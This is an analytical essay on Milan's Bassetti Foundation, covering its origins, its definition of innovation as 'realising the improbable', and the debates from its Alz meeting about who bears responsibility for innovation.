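# The Giannino Bassetti Foundation on innovation as realising the improbable, and the responsibility it brings

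## The foundation and the question it was set up to ask

The Fondazione Giannino Bassetti, usually called the Bassetti Foundation in English, is a small non-profit in Milan. It dates from 1994 and is devoted to one subject, the responsibility of people who innovate. It holds debates, keeps a large public archive online, takes part in European research projects and advises the regional government of Lombardy. Its best-known formula defines innovation as the realisation of the improbable, which means making real something that was possible but that nobody had reason to expect. Most of its ideas come from its president, Piero Bassetti, who trained as an economist and made his career in politics. Most accounts of its origins come from the foundation or from people who have worked with it, and these accounts sometimes conflict.

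### A textile family

The foundation is named after Piero's uncle Giovanni Bassetti, known as Giannino, who ran the family's household-linen company. According to MAM-e's *Bassetti*, an entry in an Italian fashion reference, the business began in 1830 as a Milan shop selling cloth and blankets, and in the 1840s it joined with a hand-weaving mill in Rescaldina, a village near Legnano. An earlier Giovanni Bassetti took control about forty years later. He died of pneumonia after a shipwreck in the Straits of Messina, and his widow Rosa took over.

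Giannino belonged to the next, industrial stage. In his doctoral thesis, *Responsible Innovation, a Narrative Approach*, which has a long chapter on the foundation, Jonathan Hankins (2017) writes that the company moved from hand looms to machines between 1906 and 1908. It had 1,500 workers when the Second World War broke out and almost 4,000 in the years after it. Hankins also describes a form of co-management, which he links to Catholic ideas of solidarity. A committee supported by the CGIL trade union looked at the company's production needs in advance and tried to settle them fairly for everyone concerned.

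Giannino had no direct heirs, so the firm passed to the sons of his brother Felice, according to the family-history site giuseppecaprotti.it. It merged into the Zucchi group in 2006, and by October 2025 the gates of the Rescaldina factory had been shut for months, according to VareseNews' *Cancelli chiusi da mesi, la Bassetti di Rescaldina* (2025).

Piero, Felice's third son, was the natural candidate for a career in management but did not stay to pursue one. He was born in Milan in 1928, earned a degree in economics from Bocconi University, and then studied at Cornell on a Fulbright scholarship and at the London School of Economics (Bassetti Foundation, 2023). He joined Milan's city council in 1956. From 1970 to 1974 he was the first president of Lombardy, a region that now has some ten million people and produces about a fifth of Italy's output. He sat in parliament from 1976 to 1982 and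 then headed Milan's chamber of commerce until 1997.

### The fitted sheet

Piero Bassetti most often explains the foundation's origin with a story about a bed sheet. During his time in the firm (the accounts give no year), the company brought out a bottom sheet with shaped corners, which made a bed much quicker to make. Hankins calls it the first fitted sheet anywhere, though only its novelty in Italian homes matters to the story.

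The company was well placed to change those homes. By Piero's account, it had a near-monopoly in its line of goods and spent more on advertising than any other textile firm in Europe had. It also worked with Pirelli on mattresses. The management knew that its business involved people's habits, because it had hired experts to study the psychology of the bed, where people slept, conceived children and gave birth.

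When Piero saw how much the new sheet was changing a daily routine, he asked his uncle, then head of the business, who had given him "the authority of changing the bed for the Italian family". His uncle answered, "I don't know, but we do make a profit!"

That reply is stronger than it sounds, because a profit means that many people chose to spend their own money on the sheet. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, whose work shaped Piero's thinking, treated profit as the reward for a valuable innovation. One could say that Italian families authorised the change themselves, one purchase at a time. But each buyer decided only about one bed. Nobody in the shop or the boardroom decided whether the country should keep house differently, and nobody had the task of looking at what followed. Piero thought the reply inadequate, which left two questions open: who authorises an innovation, and who answers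 for it afterwards? The example is useful because it is so harmless. No law forbade the sheet and no victim came forward, so no regulator or court would have had cause to ask either question.

The anecdote comes from Piero alone, in an interview he gave decades later, and it fits oddly with what he has written about his uncle elsewhere. In the Bassetti Foundation's *Giannino Bassetti. A portrait* (2011), he presents Giannino as a man who knew very well that an entrepreneur's true role is to contribute to the civil development of his society. Piero argues that while goods were scarce, almost any new product did good, and the market could reward some products and expel others. In his account, the growth of science and the damage to the environment meant that people could no longer rely on this. His examples range from atomic energy and Dolly the sheep to Velcro, the Vespa and "the new way to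 sleep with feather duvets".

The uncle is satisfied with a profit in one story and looks beyond it in the other. Both may be true of him at different times. The family treats him as more than a foil. In the preface to a 2004 biography of Giannino, the Bassetti Foundation credits him with first seeing the issue and with the money that endowed the foundation. Hankins puts his death in 1980, so the money presumably came as a bequest or an earlier gift.

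### The bomb and a book of 1959

Francesco Samorè, the foundation's general secretary, traces its origins to the atomic bombs of August 1945, when Piero Bassetti was still in his teens. In *Le cose sono di due mani, alcune in poter nostro, altre no*, the summary of a talk on artificial intelligence, Samorè writes that the bombings affected Bassetti enough to lead to *Le redini del potere* ("The Reins of Power"), the book he published with Giacomo Corna Pellegrini in 1959. Samorè describes it as a book about what it would mean to steer innovation responsibly now that technology had proved it could deeply affect people's lives. The foundation took up that question 35 years later.

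Samorè, who has also written a book about Bassetti, is reading an early work in light of what came later. Speaking in the 1990s, Bassetti himself dated his conviction to about twenty years earlier, which would be the 1970s, when he held public office. These origins are compatible, but if Samorè is right, the question started with political power over science, and Bassetti learned from the sheet that it applied equally to a linen manufacturer.

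### The meeting at Alz

The foundation's purpose got its first thorough airing at a meeting in Alz, to which Bassetti invited eight people. Hankins identifies most of them:

- Francesco Alberoni, a sociologist;
- Renato Ugo, a chemist at the University of Milan;
- Umberto Colombo, a chemical engineer and former minister for universities and research;
- Ignazio Masulli, a historian;
- Adriano De Maio, an engineer;
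- Tomaso Quattrin, then president of IBM Italy;
- Peter Goldmark, a former president of the Rockefeller Foundation in New York;
- Claudio Carlone, whose occupation he leaves out.

According to Hankins, they talked for two days. In undated English minutes from the Bassetti Foundation, Bassetti asks his guests for a clearer definition of the foundation's field and an initial plan of action. The statute then defined the field as the study of innovation in business, with particular attention to responsibility and to how new ways of producing affect society, ethics and politics.

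He then made the claim on which the foundation is based. According to the Italian minutes (Bassetti Foundation, 1999), he had long been convinced that no one in particular bears responsibility for innovation, even though it has become indispensable and is everywhere. Later in the discussion he proposed that the foundation should start by telling businesses that they were irresponsible about a very important problem. He thought a small organisation had to provoke to get a hearing, but Colombo, for one, disliked the accusation.

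The Italian and English minutes mostly agree but differ at the start. In the Italian, the conviction is Piero's own, and his uncle Giannino was merely very interested in problems of this kind. In the English, Piero connects the foundation to Giannino's conviction, and the claim is milder, saying only that responsibility is "not clearly attributed". The Italian minutes report that Piero's main interest is ethical, while the English report that he cares less about innovation as such than about the responsibility of those who develop it. The Italian minutes also place Giannino's death thirty years before the meeting and the English twenty, but only the English figure fits a death in 1980. The foundation's own records therefore differ on who first had the idea, and the sheet story supports Piero.

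The date of the meeting is also uncertain. The Italian text is headed "Alz, 30 gennaio 1999", above a line describing the document as a report of ideas from a meeting, so the date could be that of the meeting or of the write-up. Some of the remarks would fit an earlier date better. Bassetti speaks of having finally created the foundation, and of discussing the subject "with the ship in the water, for the first time", which would be odd four or five years after signing a statute. Colombo takes his figures on world inequality from a 1994 United Nations report.

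Other remarks suggest a later date. Bassetti brought papers he described as more than ten years old, including one by Alberoni from 1986, which makes a date much before 1996 unlikely. Hankins also gives 1999, but he worked from the same archive, so his date is not independent evidence. He also misreports Quattrin as citing the iPad, which Apple launched in 2010, where the minutes have "Post-It pad". 30 January 1999 was a Saturday, a likelier day for a two-day meeting of busy people than for finishing paperwork. The simplest reading is that the heading gives the date of the meeting, and that the foundation, which had existed on paper since 1994, was only then working out what to do.

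### From family foundation to partner of the region

The 1994 statute set the aim of creating, around the memory of a forerunner, "a new and widespread sense of social, civil, and political responsibility" among innovators. An early programme, the Bassetti Foundation's *Extract from the report on development activities*, divided the work into research on what the concepts mean, on the moral implications of business innovations, and on how power and responsibility actually govern innovation in an advanced capitalist society. It also complained that serious criticism of innovation by businesses hardly existed, and that small entrepreneurs often had no idea of the wider consequences of what they did.

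The foundation's practical influence came mostly through Lombardy, which Bassetti had once governed. On 3 July 2007 Giuseppe Adamoli, who chaired the commission preparing a new regional statute, told the Regional Council that Bassetti had challenged it to commit Lombardy, in the statute, to governing responsibility in innovation, ahead of the other Italian regions. The council approved the statute in spring 2008. Hankins reports that it included the concept, and he regards the foundation's influence as clear. Adamoli's speech shows that the man in charge of the drafting had Bassetti's argument in mind, but not how much of the final wording came from Bassetti. Hankins also credits the foundation with helping to draft regional laws of 2015 and 2016 that support innovative manufacturing and small businesses.

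At Alz, Goldmark had compared the foundation to a very small ship, and the first question on his checklist before sailing was whether it would have partners. According to the Bassetti Foundation, its board rewrote the statute in November 2015 so that outside bodies could join. In 2016 it became a "participation foundation", an Italian legal form in which member organisations hold seats on a board. The Lombardy region joined first, in June of that year, which brought a government into a foundation that asks who is responsible for innovation. Bassetti explained the change to Hankins by saying that the foundation could propose that people discuss a problem but did not have the millions needed to address it. He added that the new form left the power with the family.

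Two years later the foundation helped to create Lombardy's Regional Forum for Research and Innovation, an independent advisory board on the responsible governance of research. Its ten members come from an international call that draws more than 150 applications, according to the Bassetti Foundation's *Mission*. In 2024 the foundation changed form again, becoming an *Ente del Terzo Settore*, a legal category for Italian non-profit bodies. The current Italian version of *Mission* still lists Piero Bassetti as president and Samorè as general secretary, and the foundation's March 2025 newsletter also calls Bassetti president.

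### Was it first?

Hankins claims that the foundation was among the very first organisations to use the language of responsible innovation, with phrases such as "responsibility in innovation" on its website as early as 1999. Responsible innovation, or responsible research and innovation, later became the name of an academic and policy field, which rose to prominence in the mid-2000s. Hankins is an insider who has represented the foundation since 2006, and Samorè was the professional supervisor of his thesis.

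The documents support the date he gives, and the phrase may be even older. At Alz, Bassetti quoted the article of the statute that names "the responsibility of innovation" as an object of study. If that wording dates from 1994, the phrase is five years older than the website.

There is little outside confirmation. The Observatory for Responsible Innovation's *Partnering for responsibility*, from a research group at the Mines engineering school in Paris, calls the foundation "a source of inspiration", but it announces a partnership and gives no chronology. The foundation cites a 2019 handbook of responsible innovation as international recognition of its pioneering work, but Hankins co-edited that handbook.

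His co-editor René von Schomberg, the European Commission official who did most to bring the term into EU policy, told Hankins in 2016 how that had happened. He had begun thinking about responsibility at university. In the mid-2000s he grew dissatisfied with a Commission programme that focused on the risks of particular technologies and ignored innovation as a process, and the first workshops followed around the end of 2009. In the passages that Hankins prints, von Schomberg never mentions the Bassetti Foundation, although Hankins was interviewing him as its representative. Hankins also writes that the theme was "completely unheard of" in 1999, whereas Bassetti had opened the Alz meeting by telling his guests that the problem was not new. The foundation was early, and probably earlier than most, but von Schomberg's account does not support the further claim that the European field grew out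 of its work.

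## What realising the improbable means

The foundation has its own definition of innovation, which Piero Bassetti explained most fully to Sally Randles of the University of Manchester in an interview that Hankins prints. He told her that to innovate is to bring about something that is possible but improbable, and that nobody can forecast. Requiring it to be possible rules out fantasies such as a perpetual-motion machine, and requiring it to be unforeseeable rules out the next stop on a railway already under construction. Improbability also brings risk, because people who stake money or effort on something unlikely will often lose it. Bassetti says that the risk is economic and sometimes physical.

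To realise something, in Bassetti's sense, is to make it real. He placed the Italian noun, *realizzazione*, somewhere between "implementation" and "realization", and thought an English speaker would say "achievement". None of these words fits exactly, because "implementation" suggests carrying out a finished plan, "achievement" implies praise he does not intend, and "realization" can mean merely noticing something.

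The foundation's English texts have never settled on one wording. In a presentation, the Bassetti Foundation (2009) described innovation as "something previously improbable, now made real", while the motto at the top of its website is "Innovation is the ability to achieve the improbable". This small difference matters because someone can have an ability for years without using it, whereas a realisation is an event. "Realisation" suits the foundation best, since it wants to ask who brought the event about.

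A larger difference is in what has to be improbable. In the interview with Randles, it is the innovation itself. In a lecture at the London School of Economics, Bassetti (2003) said that the foundation speaks of the improbable because innovation changes the world in a direction that nobody can predict. On that account, an ordinary product could count as an innovation if its effects surprised people. Bassetti uses both meanings without noting the difference.

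### How old the phrase is

The definition is older than the Alz meeting, although Bassetti later counted it among the achievements that grew out of it. An essay on the foundation's website, dated 1986, opens by crediting him with defining innovation as "la creazione dell'improbabile", the creation of the improbable. The essay is by Francesco Alberoni, the sociologist who later came to Alz, according to the foundation's author page *Francesco Alberoni*. It is probably the 1986 paper that Bassetti took to the meeting. If the date is right, the idea existed eight years before the foundation, though Alberoni does not say where or when Bassetti had put it forward.

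Alberoni interpreted the definition in terms of physics. In a closed system, disorder (measured as entropy) tends to increase, and the system moves towards its most probable state. An open system can release disorder into its surroundings and so reach an ordered, less probable state. Living things do this, and Alberoni saw human innovation as the latest stage of the same process.

Alberoni gave the example of trying to get five heads, then five tails, and so on for thirty coin tosses. A being that knew only chance would have to keep tossing, with odds of about one in a billion for each run of thirty, while one that had grasped the pattern could lay the coins down in order. Alberoni called innovation a shortcut of this kind through chance.

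But a jumbled run of thirty is exactly as improbable as the neat one, and nobody would call it an achievement. The neat run differs in that a short rule produces it, so improbability alone cannot make something an innovation. The example also suggests, though Alberoni does not say so, that the same result can be extremely improbable for people who rely on chance and certain for someone who knows the rule and can place the coins by hand.

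Two other guests at Alz used similar language. In the Italian minutes that the Bassetti Foundation (2009) put online, the historian Ignazio Masulli says that innovation means creating opportunities and managing to put the improbable into practice. Peter Goldmark, the former Rockefeller Foundation president, said that a foundation exists to defeat the law of probability. He argued that nobody would fund a promise to make the sun rise in the east, but a sunrise in the west would be worth discussing. A western sunrise is impossible, however, and Bassetti's definition excludes the impossible. Goldmark was also talking about philanthropy. Neither man claimed to have coined the phrase, and Alberoni had already credited it to Bassetti.

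### Knowledge and power

On Bassetti's account, realising the improbable takes both new knowledge and the additional power to put it into effect. That power can be political. In business it is largely money, and Hankins (2012) explains it simply as capital in *Risk and Responsibility in Innovation*, a speech at Bocconi University. A discovery changes nobody's life until someone has the power to apply it, and power used without new knowledge produces more of what already exists.

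Bassetti's standard example is the atomic bomb. Physicists supplied the knowledge, but he says President Truman, not Einstein or Oppenheimer, decided to develop the weapon. In fact, Franklin Roosevelt approved its development, and Truman became president only in April 1945, three months before the first test. The error barely affects the argument, since Roosevelt was also a politician. Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of such bombs because physicists could not build one on their own authority.

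The correction raises the question of when the innovation took place. Bassetti says that innovation comes "when you really change something, not when you discover something". That description fits the bombing of Hiroshima better than the laboratory work, which suggests that Truman was the innovator after all.

Bassetti credits the distinction between discovering and doing to the economists Joseph Schumpeter and Richard Nelson. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911), Schumpeter described innovation as carrying out new combinations, such as a new product, a new method of production or a new market. He held that an invention has no economic importance until somebody puts it into practice. Bassetti also defines innovation as a new combination, but of knowledge and power, so governments and armies can innovate as well as firms.

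In the reference-work entry *Innovation*, Artige (2022) similarly defines innovation as people's ability to make an idea strong enough to change what happens in the world, and warns that this strength may get out of control. The Bassetti Foundation also insists on improbability.

### The five parts of 2009

The 2009 presentation sets out the definition in five parts:

1. Innovation makes real something that was improbable, which is more than novelty.
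2. It forges new links between knowledge and power, and these bring unknown objects, relations or situations into existence.
3. It is the ability to transform lifestyles, whereas invention depends heavily on science and capital.
4. It can be "poiesis-intensive", drawing on beauty and taste as well as on science and technology.
5. It is a social process that affects politics and institutions and depends on them, rather than one person's creative act.

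A new flavour of yoghurt is new but not improbable, so novelty alone does not make something an innovation. The third part is oddly worded because it makes invention the capital-intensive activity, whereas in Bassetti's account capital is what turns a discovery into an innovation. The most likely explanation is that the foundation wanted to stop people from equating innovation with laboratories and large budgets.

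The 2003 lecture has a good example of the fifth part. Bassetti said that the millions of women who chose to wear the miniskirt decided its success, rather than any political body or its designer, Mary Quant. In this case, the buyers held the surplus of power. Quant created a short skirt, and the innovation was the change in social customs that followed.

Since 2006 the foundation has used the term "poiesis-intensive innovation". "Poiesis" comes from the Greek verb for making, which is also the root of "poetry". In Hankins's account of the idea, science-intensive innovation takes place in factories, while poiesis-intensive innovation takes place in workshops, where the maker can think about appearance and use before worrying about mass production. Hankins connects this interest with the foundation's surroundings in Lombardy, which had 344,000 registered artisan businesses in 2014, with an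 average of four employees each.

Bassetti's example is the Vespa. In his account, its makers created the scooter by using small wheels instead of large ones, relying more on a feel for how people use such a machine than on advanced science. This understates the technical expertise involved, since the Vespa's designer, Corradino D'Ascanio, was an aeronautical engineer and Piaggio, which built it, was an aircraft manufacturer. However, their expertise in aeronautics does not explain why so many Italians wanted a Vespa.

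Bassetti admits that counting scooters and furniture as innovations makes it harder to distinguish innovation from novelty. He thinks much of what people call frugal innovation, meaning cheap and simplified products, is closer to novelty.

### Planned research

At Alz, Claudio Carlone made a point about responsibility that also challenges the definition of innovation as realising the improbable. According to the Bassetti Foundation's English minutes, he argued that research increasingly depends on companies, which know from the outset what results they want, and that free research hardly exists any more, except perhaps in fields like astrophysics. If he was right, company laboratories are carrying out plans rather than realising the improbable.

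Tomaso Quattrin of IBM largely agreed with him about industry, but said that many discoveries still happen almost by mistake. His examples were the Post-it pad and the internet, which had developed into something very different from the original idea.

His two examples answer Carlone in different ways. The Post-it exists because a chemist at 3M, looking for a strong glue, made a weak one, so the product itself was a surprise. The engineers who built the early internet got the working network they wanted, but were surprised by what people did with it. Carlone's objection applies only to surprises in the product. A company can plan its research in detail and still not know how its customers will live afterwards, as the Bassettis found with their fitted sheet. Carlone's own example supports this, because he complained that biotechnology raised new questions faster than anyone could answer them.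 Planned research can therefore realise the improbable in the sense of the 2003 lecture, but much industrial research would not qualify in the sense that Bassetti gave Randles.

### An innovation without merit

The definition does not require the result to be good. Bassetti told his London audience that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were "a tragic innovation, but an innovation nonetheless". He was describing a joint project with the insurer Allianz, which wanted to know whether it could keep insuring skyscrapers.

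He listed what was new about the attack: a private group had waged an undeclared war on the territory of the leading world power, turned civilian airliners into missiles, chosen its targets for their symbolic value and let a worldwide audience watch. The attackers did this without new science, by combining familiar things and seizing the planes to get the power they lacked.

Allianz's representatives disagreed that the change had occurred that morning. They saw the attack as the culmination of a gradual process, set apart by its size, while Bassetti thought it exceptional in kind as well. There is some support for both views, because how improbable an event was depends partly on how narrowly one describes it. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, so another attack on it was conceivable, but very few people expected hijacked airliners to bring down both towers.

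Many writers define innovation as something good. De Toni, in *Il decalogo dell’innovazione*, calls it a disobedience that turned out well, and considers anything that brings no real advantage a mere attempt. This raises the question of whose advantage counts, since the hijackers did what they set out to do. Bassetti avoids the problem by leaving merit out of the definition, so something can be an innovation whether or not anyone should have done it.

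### Improbable for whom, and when

Bassetti does not say whose expectations make something improbable, and the choice affects what counts as innovation. The innovator's expectations are not a suitable standard. Bassetti said in a speech for the foundation's thirtieth anniversary that people who set out to realise the improbable begin by denying that it is improbable, according to the foundation's report. The general public's expectations are no better, because nearly all technical progress surprises people who have not been following it.

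His account of the two surpluses suggests a better answer, although he does not state it. A thing is improbable in the relevant sense if well-informed people who lack the innovator's extra knowledge and power think it unlikely. They are in the position of Alberoni's coin-tosser, watching someone who already knows the pattern.

The timing of the judgement matters as much. When President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, American astronauts had spent fifteen minutes in space. By July 1969, after years of public preparation, informed people thought that a landing might well succeed. The sensible time to judge is therefore before anyone commits serious power to the project, and the worst time is after it has succeeded, because success makes most things look inevitable.

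Small, expected improvements never meet the foundation's definition of innovation. Schumpeter made a similar distinction when he remarked that nobody gets a railway by adding more mail coaches. At Alz, however, Umberto Colombo used the word "innovation" for these small steps, which he said spread easily among Italy's small firms. Read strictly, the foundation's definition excludes much of its neighbours' work.

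A long series of small steps is harder to classify. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling at a regular rate, and for decades it roughly did. The industry expected each step, so the series was not an innovation under the first part of the 2009 definition. But it was an enormous one under the third part, because together the steps transformed how people live.

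Bassetti could reply that nobody forecast what people would do with cheap chips, which again places the improbability in the effects. That would save the definition, but it would also mean that people cannot be sure they are innovating at the time they act.

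## Why the power to innovate brings responsibility, and to whom

Bassetti's argument is spread across the interviews that Hankins prints and the minutes of the Alz meeting. He never set it out step by step, so the numbered version below is a reconstruction, and he might have put it differently.

1. An innovation changes how people live, and nobody asks them first.
2. Only people with a surplus of power can bring such a change about.
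3. Nobody can forecast its effects, so neither insurance beforehand nor liability afterwards covers them.
4. People who use their power to change other people's lives should take charge of the effects that nothing else covers.
5. Those with the power to innovate therefore owe a forward-looking responsibility, meaning a duty to take charge of what may follow, whether or not anyone could later blame them for it.

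Bassetti takes the fourth step, the moral one, for granted, but without it the first three only describe a gap in insurance and law. His guests at Alz disputed something in almost every step.

### Profit and the balance of progress

The uncle replied that the fitted sheet made a profit. If buying something amounts to agreeing to it, his reply counts against the first premise. Bassetti rejects this defence, and according to Hankins he often cites the atomic bomb as his reason. The bomb shows that some innovations never pass through a market. It is a poor test of whether profit is a good guide to those that do, because nobody was selling it to the public.

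Von Schomberg (2019), in *Why Responsible Innovation?*, points out that drug companies neglect malaria because medicines for rich countries earn more. Profit there depends on how much patients can pay as well as on how much good a drug would do. It also doesn't reflect a product's effects on people who don't buy it. At Alz, Masulli called the market "by definition irresponsible" and asked whether the others were content that responsibility for innovation had passed to it from political institutions.

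The chemist Renato Ugo objected more broadly that people end up better off even if nobody asks their permission. According to the Bassetti Foundation's English minutes, he said that life expectancy in Asia and Africa had risen from 40 to between 65 and 70 in thirty years, and in the West from 65 to 82. He argued that society kept developing despite its mistakes and without anyone taking precise political responsibility, so the real problem was how to control this growth and speed it up.

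His figures overstated life expectancy in Africa, which was still below 55 in the late 1990s, but the improvement was real. Bassetti accepted that innovation had improved living conditions, but asked who decides what counts as an improvement. His uncle, a Catholic, might have measured it by how many people his work helped into Heaven. Later generations measured it by wealth, and had begun to doubt that measure. Colombo had already given a reason for doubt. By his figures, the richest fifth of the world's population earned 32 times as much as the poorest fifth in 1970 and 66 times as much by the time he spoke. Overall gains can hide a bad distribution, and past benefits are little guide to the effects of an innovation unlike earlier ones.

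Ugo's point does change what responsibility must include. The essay *Responsible innovation and irresponsible stagnation* argues that failing to innovate is irresponsible too. If power brings responsibility, people who could develop a malaria drug but choose not to are also responsible for that choice. Bassetti told Hankins that critics had called him a reactionary for wanting to limit human inventiveness. He could have replied that his argument applies equally to innovations that powerful people hold back.

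### Whose power?

The second premise assumes that somebody in particular holds the power to innovate. Alberoni doubted this at Alz. He saw history as people doing unrelated things whose results become common property, with society reacting only later, in a panic or a reform that nobody could have predicted. Carlone disagreed, at least about industry, where he thought the entrepreneur now managed both the research and its results.

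The engineer Adriano De Maio said that responsibility was shifting. He thought companies had become so short-sighted that long-term research was passing to universities and other public bodies, so politicians increasingly decided what to fund. He also said that researchers courted public opinion by announcing results that were often neither new nor research. He did not know who should help society adjust to the pace of change.

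Bassetti drew a more general conclusion than De Maio. He said the true risk was that responsibility was passing from people to systems, and that nobody was ready for this. He thought people in the Middle Ages might have known how to manage it, since by his account they built cathedrals without architects or plans. But the great cathedrals had master masons, some of whose drawings survive, so even there people were in charge. Bassetti then asked his guests to decide whether responsibility was still a problem for individuals and, if so, for which ones. The minutes record no agreed answer.

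One practical test would be to ask who could have stopped the innovation. The head of the company could have stopped the fitted sheet, and the president of the United States could have stopped the atomic bomb. Many people contributed to both, but they did not all have the same power to refuse. The test gives no useful answer for the miniskirt, which had millions of buyers. His second premise is strongest for innovations that need a large commitment from a few people, and it weakens as more people share the power.

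### One ship in ten

Bassetti uses shipping to explain why insurance cannot replace responsibility. If a ship and its cargo are worth €100,000 and one ship in ten sinks, the expected loss per voyage is €10,000, which is also the fair premium before the insurer's costs and profit. Ten owners together pay €100,000, enough to replace the one ship they lose on average.

With only ten ships, the insurer is gambling, because there is about a one in four chance that two or more will sink. With a thousand ships, the number lost will nearly always be between 70 and 130, if they sink independently of one another. Merchants could therefore turn a frightening danger into a regular expense. Bassetti thinks capitalism would have been impossible without this.

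The calculation needs two numbers, the chance of a loss and its size. A new technology may have no record from which to estimate either. If the chance of losing the €100,000 ship could be anything from one in a thousand to one in five, the fair premium could be anything from €100 to €20,000. If nobody can say what the loss would be, insurers can't calculate a premium at all. Bassetti calls this "absolute risk", and his example is the attack of 11 September 2001, which left insurers covering losses from an event they had not thought possible.

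Insurers sometimes cover things without a track record, such as the first flight of a new rocket, but they then base the price on judgement rather than on past failure rates. Expert judgements can be badly wrong. Von Schomberg (2013), in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, reports that technicians put the failure rate of biometric identification at one in many millions, but in practice one passport in five did not read correctly.

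In 1921 the economist Frank Knight similarly distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. He explained profit as the reward for bearing uncertainty that no insurer will take on. This partly supports the uncle's reply, but an entrepreneur bears only the uncertainty about the business, while people who receive no share of the profit bear the uncertainty about their own way of life.

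Liability after the event is not enough either. It requires an identifiable harm, a victim who can prove the cause, and a defendant who still exists and can pay. The harm from asbestos was eventually identified, but its diseases take decades to appear, and compensation cannot undo the deaths. Von Schomberg cites an estimate that asbestos will have killed 400,000 people in Europe.

### The Collingridge dilemma

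Shipowners could learn the odds by losing ships, but with a technology that spreads quickly, people may learn them too late to act. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they do not know what it will do to society. By the time they know, companies have built factories, customers have formed habits, and the technology has become difficult to change. *Adapt or perish?*, an article on European research funding, treats this dilemma as a well-known challenge for any research that tries to anticipate social effects.

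Nuclear power is a clear case. Von Schomberg notes that companies built plants throughout the 1950s and 1960s with very little democratic interference, and that people did not acknowledge until the early 1970s that they had no solution for storing the waste, which the plants were already producing.

The dilemma supports Bassetti's emphasis on power, because whoever acts first has the most control. It also limits what he can demand, because innovators have that control when they know least about the effects, so they could not fulfil a duty to know them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later without great difficulty. Applied to Bassetti's argument, this makes forward-looking responsibility mean starting small, watching what happens and staying able to reverse the decision. Reversal is easier for a linen company, which can stop making a sheet within a season,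 than for a country with nuclear waste, which has to look after it for thousands of years.

Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation often cite the dilemma but rarely engage with Collingridge's work in depth. According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and actors with power. The assumption about actors is also Bassetti's second premise. If nobody has the power to steer innovation, it makes no difference whether the knowledge comes early or late.

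### Can anyone carry this responsibility?

Later in the Alz meeting, Ugo returned to the question of control. He said that an entrepreneur starts a process but cannot follow it to the end. In the Bassetti Foundation's Italian minutes, he calls the entrepreneur "di fatto irresponsabile" (irresponsible in practice), though not because the entrepreneur doesn't want to be responsible. If people are only obliged to do what they can, this undermines the conclusion.

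It does rule out a duty to control every consequence. In 1859 an English settler, Thomas Austin, released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Australia, and their descendants overran much of the continent. He could not have controlled their spread, but that was a good reason to think harder before releasing them. Ugo seems to have seen this, because he went on to ask how an entrepreneur who cannot manage the whole process might still make sure that it is responsible.

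Umberto Colombo, the former minister, thought that adding ethics to an entrepreneur's main motivation was utopian and possibly dangerous, because it might damage the "animal spirits" that make people invest. This was the economist John Maynard Keynes's term for the urge to act without waiting for a full calculation. Colombo had sat on an advisory board of the oil company Mobil and had seen how fixated companies were on immediate profit. He wanted to tell those that cut long-term research that they were being stupid rather than unethical. Goldmark agreed and suggested making the ethical dimension a test of performance.

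This is good advice where a company's long-term interest coincides with everyone else's, but it doesn't help with malaria, which a drug company can neglect indefinitely without harming itself. Colombo's doubts about business still applied two decades later. Andrew Maynard and Elizabeth Garbee, whose abstract Hankins (2019) reproduces in *International Handbook on Responsible innovation*, write that the field's main concepts do not necessarily produce responsible innovation "in the hard light of commercial reality". Unlike Colombo, they conclude that entrepreneurs need their own culture of responsibility.

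Colombo also saw "an ideological prejudice" in Bassetti's claim that certain groups were irresponsible. Entrepreneurs and the media were responsible, he said, but by a different scale of values. The minutes record no reply from Bassetti. Part of the quarrel is over the word "irresponsible", which can be an insult meaning careless, or can mean that nobody has given a person the job of answering for something. Ugo used it in the second sense in his Italian remark, and that sense also fits Bassetti's opening claim at the meeting. But Bassetti had meant to provoke, and Colombo had reason to take the word as an insult.

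Masulli objected to the remedy. As a historian, he thought that nobody could teach people to be more responsible or to think of future generations. This does not refute Bassetti's argument, since people can have duties that nobody has managed to teach them, but it is awkward for a foundation whose statute promises to spread a sense of responsibility. Masulli wanted instead to redesign innovation so that it could be used only as a tool for change. That conflicts with the third premise, because designers cannot rule out uses that nobody has thought of. Microsoft made its Kinect sensor for video games, but von Schomberg describes surgeons using it in keyhole operations, which Microsoft had not foreseen.

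### Responsible to whom?

Quattrin of IBM first raised this question at Alz, and said it was easy to answer with a set of laws or a clear code of ethics and much harder without one. Bassetti devoted the second half of the discussion to it. Alberoni suggested that Bassetti meant people who answer to themselves. That may describe a conscientious person well, but it gives everyone else no way to object.

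The foundation's first answer was shared ethics. Bassetti recalls that everyone at Alz thought it was clear that a responsible person behaves correctly, that correctly means ethically, and that ethics essentially meant the Ten Commandments. The foundation then looked at how ethics worked in practice, for example on hospital boards that judged whether a therapy was acceptable. Secular ethics had rejected the authority of the Church, but it was not clear what had replaced it, and disputes over the life sciences later made the disagreement obvious. After two or three years the foundation concluded that ethical criteria were "extremely fragile". Bassetti says that when people believed in God, God was responsible for where humanity was going, and now people have to take on that responsibility themselves.

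The second answer was anticipation, in which innovators say in advance what their innovation will do so that everyone can decide knowingly. Bassetti came to see that this was not enough, because people can knowingly make irresponsible decisions. A manufacturer who sells a product knowing that it will poison people has anticipated the effects but is still acting irresponsibly. The third premise raises a further difficulty, which Bassetti does not mention in this connection. If nobody can forecast what an innovation will do, people never have the knowledge they would need to decide knowingly.

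He then turned to politics, arguing that responsibility concerns how innovation changes history and that, in a democracy, citizens should decide how it does so. Asked about responsible innovation, he said that "we are interested in whether it is democratic or not", and added that it remained to be seen whether the democratic innovations were responsible. Hankins takes this to mean that a better way of deciding should lead to better decisions.

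Bassetti was right to leave that last question open. In the early twentieth century, elected legislatures in about thirty American states passed laws for the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit. The laws were new, changed lives and had majority support. Democratic decisions can also come too late to prevent heavy spending. Von Schomberg describes a Dutch project for electronic patient records that the senate rejected in 2011 over privacy, after it had taken fifteen years and €300 million.

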